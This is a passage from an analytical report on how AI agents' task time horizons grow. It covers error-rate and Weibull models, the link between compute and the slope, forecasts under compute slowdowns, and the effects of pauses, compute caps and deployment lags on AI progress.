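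OpenAI's figures could easily reflect a change in the tasks researchers delegate. The median researcher's daily use of agents rose from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October, so researchers were probably delegating work they had previously kept. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, so a shift between kinds of work would also change the average. If researchers learned what agents were bad at and stopped delegating it, that could instead have raised the measured success rate.

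The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures that have little to do with task length. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If the success curve is as flat as OpenAI's October figures imply, that cuts the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds. If more than one request in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

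Small errors in the success rates can also change the measured slope. If OpenAI's October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. The 80% horizon would then have doubled every six months since March, instead of barely growing. The 50% horizon would have hardly changed, which makes it a better guide to the slope. It doubled about every five months on OpenAI's data.

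The gap in level is harder to dispute. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. However, a single round of tests can't show whether that gap is growing.

### How long a change of slope takes to show

Even if every measurement were unbiased, a change in the slope would take a while to show up. When an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, the standard error of its slope is

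SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, t̄ is the average release date, and σ is the typical scatter of the models around the line, in doublings. The error is smaller when there are more models and when their release dates are more spread out.

Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to seven, so the slope falls by 1.6 doublings a year. Companies release eight leading models a year at even intervals, and the scatter around the trend is half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4 in the horizon. After six months there are four new models, and the squared deviations of their release dates from the mean date, measured in years, sum to 0.078. The standard error of the slope is then 0.5/√0.078, or about 1.8 doublings a year, which is larger than the change.

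| Time since the change | New models | Standard error (doublings per year) | Size of the change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 months | 6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 18 months | 12 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

By the usual standard of about two standard errors, a near-halving of the slope would be indistinguishable from noise after six months but detectable after a year. The real wait would be slightly longer, because this estimate treats the old slope as known exactly. An analyst who assumed that the new line began exactly where the old one ended could detect the change in about six months, but might mistake a one-off drop for a flatter slope.

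The wait also depends heavily on the quality of the measurements. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from five to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about one doubling. If every new model's horizon were that uncertain, the change would be only 1.3 standard errors after a year and would take about a year and a half to exceed two standard errors. Longer tasks can shorten the wait by narrowing these intervals, if the tasks' recorded lengths are right.

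Naam's comparison covers an even shorter period, with five monthly readings from June to October. With so few readings, the difference between doubling times of 3.6 and seven months would reach two standard errors only if each horizon were accurate to within about 16%. But in OpenAI's October data, changing one success rate by three percentage points moves the 80% horizon by about 70%.

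## Why do horizons grow exponentially, and what sets the rate?

The simplest explanation treats a long task as a chain of steps. Suppose an agent fails each step with probability e, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then (1 − e)^n. Setting that to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

An agent that fails 1% of its steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138 steps, though it raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.5%. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling each time.

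Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied this idea to METR's first results, replacing steps with human time. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one, so it can't reach a 16-hour horizon just by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

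The constant-error model doesn't explain why error rates should keep falling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) link the decline to training compute in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Error typically falls as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. Developers have increased compute exponentially, so error rates should fall exponentially and horizons should rise exponentially.

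### Does the constant-error model fit?

Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.22/e steps, so its 50% horizon should always be about 3.1 times as long. Measured ratios between the two horizons are higher.

| Case | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant-error model | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 4 |
| Average implied by METR's original suite | about 5 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, October 2026 | about 8 |
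| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 11 |

The third row follows from the typical steepness of METR's success curves, a β of roughly 0.6 according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio close enough to 3.1, given the noise. The later ratios are harder to dismiss as noise, although errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the fitted curves and so exaggerate the difference from 3.1.

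The success rates that OpenAI published for its research tasks can be used to test the model without fitting a curve. The model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout a task, so doubling the task's length should square the success rate. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies about 5% for tasks twice as long, but they completed 13%. In October, the prediction for the longer tasks was 21%, and agents completed 35%. In both months, success fell more slowly with length than the model predicts.

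One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps on half the tasks and 10% of steps on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on about 80% of four-step tasks and about 50% of 17-step tasks. The task length at 50% success is therefore roughly four times the length at 80%, even though the error rate is constant within every task.

In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon. If it had even odds of success on each of those tasks, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Much of what keeps a model from a longer horizon must therefore be kinds of work it can't do at all, and making fewer random mistakes wouldn't fix that.

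Another possibility is that errors become less likely as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines fail:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the time scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. If k is 0.6, the ratio between the two horizons is 6.6. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant-error model was probably wrong.

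A k below 1 can arise because an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on or because the data mix easy and hard tasks, and aggregate data can't separate these explanations. They imply different slopes. If tasks only differ in difficulty, halving every error rate still doubles the horizon. If the failure rate falls during a task, halving it at every point multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k), or about 3.2 when k is 0.6. In both cases, a steady fall in errors still produces exponential growth in the horizon.

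Hamilton also found that newer models fail less often overall but show no clear trend in k. That fits METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate. Horizons at high reliability are much less certain. The Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon that is 20 times shorter.

### From compute to the slope

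Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the slope from the growth of computing power. They start by assuming that the horizon Y is a power law in effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

With γ at 0.5, for example, four times the effective compute would double the horizon. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so, with growth measured in doublings per year,

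growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use experimental compute E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth of A = constant × E^a / A^b

More experimental compute speeds up progress, while b captures the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at a constant rate. Were algorithms to improve faster than that, A^b would outrun E^a and progress would slow down. Were they to improve more slowly, the opposite would happen. At the balance point, E^a and A^b grow equally fast, so

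growth of A = (a/b) × growth of E

The final assumption is that developers divide their research and development compute R between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as R:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + a/b) × growth of R

If γ and a/b stay constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. Whitfill and colleagues use this to forecast how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay long horizons. They infer that γ is constant because both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

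They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for a/b at OpenAI. Together, these values imply that horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. For horizons to double every seven months, compute would then have to double about every six months. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI, where horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

Exponential growth in both compute and horizons doesn't establish that compute was the cause, because other inputs grew exponentially too. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to their model, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. On the same estimates, an extra doubling of research labour each year would add about 0.3 horizon doublings a year. The main version of their model leaves out labour, so it rules out a software-only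 singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms at a runaway pace without more hardware.

### Testing the power law

If the power law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

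Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's 2025 study of different domains. The method assumes that success falls with task length about as steeply as on METR's own suite, then finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. They also measured Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The resulting 30 data points span about four orders of magnitude in compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope fit the remaining variation with an R² of 0.906. The points levelled off slightly at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied across the family. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error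 raised the R² to 0.949.

The estimated γ of 0.454 means that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. Working backwards from METR's trend, Whitfill and colleagues infer that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times, so the split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain.

The test supports only part of the equation. It covers two families from 2024, relies heavily on inferred horizons, and doesn't examine whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that other theories could explain the same straight line. A curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

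The measured γ also doesn't follow from the usual scaling laws. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error under those laws takes about 90 times as much training compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, the constant-error model would then give a doubling time of about 20 months. If failure rates fall during a task, with k at 0.6, the requirement drops from 90 times to about 15, still far above 4.6. The scaling laws describe errors in predicting the next piece of text, many of which probably don't affect whether a task succeeds.

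The faster growth since 2024 is harder for the equation to explain. With the same constants, compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. OpenAI's projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used, had compute growing at about its historical rate until 2028. If those projections were roughly right, either the return on compute rose, something other than compute contributed, or the speed-up is partly temporary.

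Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that compute isn't the whole explanation. METR investigated the company's internal data for 11 weeks, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and ruled out extra compute as the cause. But outsiders can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

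### One-off gains and lasting changes

In the growth equation, a one-off gain such as a better scaffold raises the constant in front of the power law. A lasting change in slope requires a change in γ, a/b or the growth of compute.

A one-off gain that arrives gradually can look identical to a permanently faster trend for years. Suppose horizons double every seven months, and a new training method adds a fourfold gain spread evenly over two years. The underlying trend produces 3.4 doublings in that time and the new method adds two more, so the doubling time appears to be 4.4 months. Once developers have used up the gain, the doubling time returns to seven months. The table compares this with a permanent change to 4.4 months, starting from a one-hour horizon.

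| | Horizon after two years | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 11 hours | 116 hours |
| Fourfold one-off gain | 43 hours | 464 hours |
| Lasting change of slope | 43 hours | about 1,850 hours |

After two years the horizons are equal, but after four they differ by a factor of four. The one-off gain still brings every later milestone forward by 14 months. That lead may shrink, though, if the gain came from an algorithm that researchers would have discovered later anyway, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

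One-off gains could explain the whole speed-up since 2024 only if they totaled about 25-fold and were still arriving in late 2026. A single improvement probably didn't do that, but several overlapping ones might have. The older seven-month trend probably included gains of this kind too, so a steady slope may simply mean that developers keep finding new ones. The future slope depends on whether they can find them at the same pace.

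How long a speed-up lasts is therefore evidence about its cause. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up at Anthropic but could not explain why it continued. Its persistence suggests a cause that keeps renewing itself, although a one-off gain that arrived gradually could look the same over a year.

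### Would later doublings come easier or harder?

In a simple case of superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite within ten times the first doubling time. An infinite horizon only means that an agent succeeds at least half the time, however long the task is. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so anyone who expects AI to match skilled people at work of any length should expect the trend to bend upwards at some point.

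Later doublings might come easier because general skills carry over to longer tasks. An agent that can plan a week's work, keep track of what it has tried and notice when an approach is failing may need little more to manage a month's work. The constant-error model can show why, since only the errors an agent fails to repair in time limit its horizon.

| Share of errors caught | 50% horizon with errors in 1% of steps |
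|---|---|
| None | 69 steps |
| 50% | 138 steps |
| 75% | 277 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 95% | 1,386 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising the share of errors an agent catches from 0% to 50% doubles its horizon, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. Doublings would therefore come faster and faster if that share rose by the same number of percentage points each year, but growth would stay exponential if the share of errors missed halved at regular intervals. The argument for superexponential growth thus depends on both whether and how error-catching improves.

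People seem to recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. Ord notes that in METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant error rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Hamilton estimates k for people at 0.37, well below that of any leading model. If newer agents were gaining people's ability to fail less often as a task goes on, their k should be falling, but so far it shows little sign of that. This is weak evidence against the idea that doublings get easier, because Hamilton had limited data, and an agent that improved equally at catching errors throughout a task would keep the same k.

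Longer tasks may also be harder in ways that extra reliability doesn't solve. In a large project, each new step has more earlier work to conflict with, and a poor design decision in the first week can break something in the fourth. If the chance of error per step rose with the square root of the task's length, halving all error rates would lengthen the horizon by only 59% instead of doubling it. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis also suggests that each further doubling of task length, measured in human time, can be harder to achieve than the last.

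Diminishing returns would have a similar effect. In the slightly better-fitting version of Whitfill and colleagues' curve, γ falls as compute grows, so each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Even if γ is constant, experimental compute has to keep growing exponentially to offset ideas getting harder to find. If it stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

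Naam also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that projects a runaway increase in AI capabilities. But the data series is too short and noisy to rule out acceleration.

The other main argument for superexponential growth is that AI can take over the research that improves AI. Research labour would then grow much faster than hiring alone allows, and better models would add even more. For that reason, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the current trend lines much past tasks that take one working month. It also mentions that bottlenecks might slow compute growth around 2030, which would slow the growth of time horizons. In the growth equation, faster growth in AI labour could offset slower growth in compute, but only to the extent that researchers can improve algorithms without running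 more experiments.

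## What would slower growth in compute, or a deliberate pause, do?

If horizons grow in proportion to compute, slower compute growth delays every future milestone, and the most distant ones are delayed most. The length of the delay depends on when the slowdown starts and how much of the current growth comes from compute. A lasting limit on compute growth would have the same effect, but a pause of a few weeks would barely change the trend.

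### A forecast from OpenAI's spending projection

Whitfill and colleagues applied their growth equation to OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assumed that a dollar would keep buying more computation at the 2018–2025 rate of improvement, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. OpenAI's record then gave them the conversion from compute to horizons:

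future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the old trend continued, AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. Slower compute growth would delay that to 2033. It would delay an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by seven years, but a 50% success rate on week-long tasks by only two.

Harder milestones slip further because a slowdown only affects growth that is still to come when it starts. If growth drops to a fraction r of its old rate at date S, a milestone that the old trend put at a later date T is late by

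delay = (T − S) × (1/r − 1)

If growth falls to a third of its earlier rate, for example, a milestone due one year after the slowdown starts arrives two years late, and one due two years after it starts arrives four years late. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth toward a given length falls in the slow period.

The published delays are roughly what this formula gives for a fall to a third. With a seven-month doubling time, the 50% horizon takes about 14 months to go from a week to a month, and the 80% horizon reaches a month about 16 months after that. The delay grows by two years over the first interval and three over the second, which is about two years for each year on the old trend.

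Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. The delays they forecast are a lower bound if returns to compute diminish. When they repeated the forecast with their diminishing-returns curve, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

### What 2026 has changed

The forecast starts from a doubling time of roughly seven months, which is already out of date. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of one working week in September 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal cites, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027, too early for a slowdown that begins in 2028 to delay it.

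The seven-year delay at 80% success shrinks too. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches one month around the start of 2028. If it is only an eleventh, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, it reaches one month about four months later. In that case, if growth slowed to a third of its previous rate in January 2028, the delay would be eight months.

OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since the September 2025 projection, which could postpone the slowdown or make it milder. If growth falls to a third of its earlier rate, each year of postponement shortens the delay by two years for any milestone that would still come after the slowdown starts.

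The steeper slope also makes the equation harder to apply, because horizons now double about twice as fast as they did, and compute growth alone doesn't seem to account for that. The effect of a compute slowdown now depends on where the extra growth comes from. The table starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months and cuts compute growth to a third.

| Source of the extra growth since 2024 | Doubling time after the slowdown |
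|---|---|
| Compute now yields more | about 11 months |
| Another cause, which continues | about 5.5 months |
| One-off gains, which run out | about 21 months |

If growth sped up because compute now yields more than before, the full rate of 3.3 doublings a year falls to a third. If it sped up for another lasting reason, only the older 1.7 doublings a year fall to a third, and the other 1.6 continue. If the extra growth came from one-off gains that developers have used up by the time compute growth slows, only a third of the older 1.7 remains. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but that finding is compatible with all three explanations.

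### What limits compute

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because lead times were getting longer. A lead time here is the wait between planning a project to build a new model and deploying the model. The more a company spends, the slower the thing it has to wait for:

| What the company must do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent AI chips | under $30 million | almost none |
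| Buy AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI thinks investors will expand compute in steps, although they could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Because the returns are so uncertain, it expects them to invest, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to invest more. Longer lead times make each step slower, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

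Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that until about 2035.

An extra year per tenfold increase in investment leads to a five-year delay because the extra waits accumulate over successive rounds. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each round of investment takes about four months longer than the one before. Getting from $15 billion to near $1 trillion takes about five rounds, and extra waits of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months add up to five years. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would cut the total delay to less than two years.

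Power is one of the slower constraints to relieve. Colossus, xAI's data centre for more than 100,000 chips, needs around 300 megawatts. A data centre ten times that size would need more than a gigawatt, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. New chip-making equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and must then be installed. AI chips also need fast memory, and a shortage of it limits both how many chips developers can buy and how large a model they can run efficiently.

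Lead times can be shortened. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. With better benchmarks, investors might also be able to judge what a model is worth before it is deployed. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown after considering these possibilities.

Training compute can grow faster than a company's total compute for a while, because the company can move chips from other work into training. For this reason, Epoch AI thought training compute might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Whitfill and colleagues, citing an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, put training at about a tenth of the company's compute. Starting from that share, if total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and chips don't get cheaper, fivefold annual growth in training compute would take 23% of the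 total after one year, 52% after two, and more than all of it after three. Moving chips into training also leaves fewer for experiments, which slows the search for better algorithms.

Companies must also earn enough to justify the next round, and they need compute to earn it. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in that quarter. He thought this could not last because there wasn't enough compute to serve the demand. Rapid revenue growth therefore makes new data centres easier to finance, but takes chips away from research until they open.

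Estimates of when growth must slow range from about now to the end of the decade. Epoch AI's estimate has growth in training compute slowing in 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's projection has growth slowing around 2028. In its assessment of Anthropic, as quoted by Zvi, METR found no sign that compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the 12 months to October 2027. But METR said it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Epoch AI's growth figure is also old and based on only two readings of OpenAI's spending, about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year in mid-2025.

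### Could research labour make up for it?

The main objection to the compute forecast is that it leaves out the work of human and AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues accept that the forecast fails if AI labour can drive progress without more hardware.

Their extension gives labour L a share in that progress. In the notation of the growth equation, with A for algorithms and E for experimental compute, it reads

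growth of A = (a/b) × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of L)

The weights are estimates for OpenAI. Labour has a weight of two-thirds, but including it barely changes the forecast, because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute, and compute also raises horizons directly through bigger training runs. Whitfill and colleagues add that labour growth might slow along with compute growth, since the same investment pays for both.

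AI agents could change this, because a company can add them much faster than it can hire people. If OpenAI's compute doubled once a year instead of twice, horizons would double about 0.6 fewer times a year, using Whitfill and colleagues' constants. Research labour would have to grow by an extra factor of four every year to make up the difference.

OpenAI's use of agents is growing faster than that. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026, and daily use at the 90th percentile doubled to $23,000. But doubling spending on agents doesn't double the research they do, and the agents also run on compute.

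OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. To turn those answers into research speed, one needs a formula for how labour and compute combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

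software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, losing 30% of compute slows progress by 15%, and losing 40% of labour slows it by about 25%. The researchers therefore valued their agents as if the agents sped up research by about 17% to 32%. That speedup is substantial but far too small to replace growth in compute, though people may be poor at judging such trades.

The formula also suggests that, with research compute fixed, doubling the rate of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy more compute for them, so the two inputs tend to rise together. A limit on compute would therefore also remove part of the benefit of AI labour, which is why he favours rules that restrict research compute.

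### Pauses and caps

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Pacing means delaying when developers build AI of a given capability.

A complete six-month halt would delay every later milestone by six months and leave the slope unchanged afterwards. A partial halt would delay them less. If a company stops only its large training runs, while chips keep arriving and researchers keep experimenting, the next model starts with nearly the compute and algorithms it would have had anyway, so later milestones are hardly delayed.

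The pauses of 2026 were short and partial. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime.

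At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a complete six-week halt lowers the horizon at every later date by about 25%. This drop is less than half a doubling. Individual models typically fall about half a doubling from the trend line, so nobody could pick out the effect of the halt on METR's chart.

Amodei has called for pacing that would give society an extra year or two. Gaining that much time without a long halt requires a large and lasting cut in growth. Suppose horizons reach a working week in September 2026 and double every 3.6 months until the cut begins in January 2027.

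| Milestone at 50% success | Cut in growth to gain one year | Cut in growth to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 78% | 88% |
| Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) | 42% | 60% |

If horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute growth has to fall by the same percentages. The cuts for month-long tasks are so deep because that milestone is only about three months away in January, which leaves little growth to slow. Starting later would require an even deeper cut to achieve the same delay.

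Some proposals limit the share of a company's compute that can go to making AI more capable, but not the total compute it owns. Larsen and Dean suggest moving chips to serving customers and safety research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up driven by AI research, by about a year. In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute.

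The growth equation gives nearly the same answer. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as OpenAI's research and training compute roughly did until 2025, research compute returns to its old level after about a year. It then grows as fast as before, but a year behind. If total compute doubled only once a year, the delay would be about two years. A cap on the share of compute therefore causes a fixed delay, like a long pause spread over time, and only a limit on the growth of research compute permanently lowers the slope. The agreement with Larsen and Dean's estimate may be partly luck, since they call it rough and were forecasting a different event.

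Developers could instead restrict which models their researchers use. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable models, and it wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately, but a lag or freeze on the models used for research to matter more in the long run. A lag has little effect while AI's help is modest or improving slowly. If new models would make research four times as fast and the permitted older ones only twice as fast, the lag halves the pace. A 14-day lag would rarely make that much difference, because two-week-old models are almost as good as new ones.

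OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a ceiling instead. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to pass common limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Growth would continue as before up to the limit, then stop until the safety work was done. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Horizons could keep growing under a perplexity limit alone, because reinforcement learning and inference compute can make a model better at long tasks without improving its predictions. Pachocki suggested using other measurements as well, but didn't say where the first limit should be.

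### If only some developers slow down

METR's trend follows the best models from any company, so one company's pause delays it only until a rival catches up. A year-long pause by a developer with a three-month lead would delay the trend by about three months. Even a short pause can lose a developer much of its lead. Amodei said that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was delaying a release in that case, which shifts the trend in public models but need not slow development inside the company.

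If AI development slowed across the United States, Chinese developers could continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies. But they rely heavily on American work, training on the outputs of American models and reusing methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Slower American progress would give them less to copy, so progress at the frontier would probably slow overall, though by less than at the American companies.

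American companies also have more compute to give up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If both countries now devote the same share to capabilities research, the United States could cut its research compute 4.3-fold and still have about twice as much as China. Parrack considers the case in which China pools its chips and the United States doesn't, which would make that lead less secure.

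Any agreed limit also needs a way to catch companies that break it. Because a developer could hide prohibited research on unmonitored chips, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Voluntary pauses are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute and promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Those figures would show a move away from capabilities research well before the horizon trend did.

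## Did reinforcement learning steepen the trend, and will the effect last?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the largest cause of the faster growth since 2024. But developers scaled it up rapidly from almost nothing, and they can't repeat that. In 2025 and early 2026, several analysts expected the trend to flatten in 2026 or 2027, once RL used about as much compute as pre-training. The November 2026 readings show no slowdown, though one that began in the summer would barely be visible yet.

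### How RL lengthens horizons

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and most of that text is finished work. A published program rarely comes with its failed versions, so a pre-trained model has seen few examples of someone running a test, reading the error message and trying again. In reinforcement learning, the model makes such attempts itself, and a program scores the results.

One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25. The passing attempts score 0.75 above the average and the failing ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

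RL can teach a model to check its work even if developers don't reward checking directly. Suppose a model checks its work in 20% of its attempts, and passes 60% of the time when it does and 30% when it doesn't. Checking then appears in a third of the passing attempts but only an eighth of the failing ones, so rewarding passes makes checking more common. In the same way, RL favours recovering from a failed command and continuing to use tools until the tests pass.

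These habits matter little on a short question, because a model that answers in one step has no error message to read or earlier step to repair. On a long task, the benefit compounds over many steps. Suppose RL cuts the share of steps at which an agent gives up or loses track of its work from 5% to 0.5%. Under the constant-error model, the agent's 50% horizon grows tenfold, while its score on one-step questions rises only from 95% to 99.5%.

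The evidence that RL lengthened horizons this way is mostly indirect. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. It attributes this largely to models making better use of longer reasoning and more tool calls. Hamilton's data fit less well, because failure rates fall during a task in much the same way for newer and older agents.

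### The case that RL caused the break

The timing suggests that reinforcement learning steepened the trend. The horizon doubled three times in the seven months between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, when the older trend would have produced one doubling. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1 and released it four months later. o3 was much better than o1 at METR's tasks.

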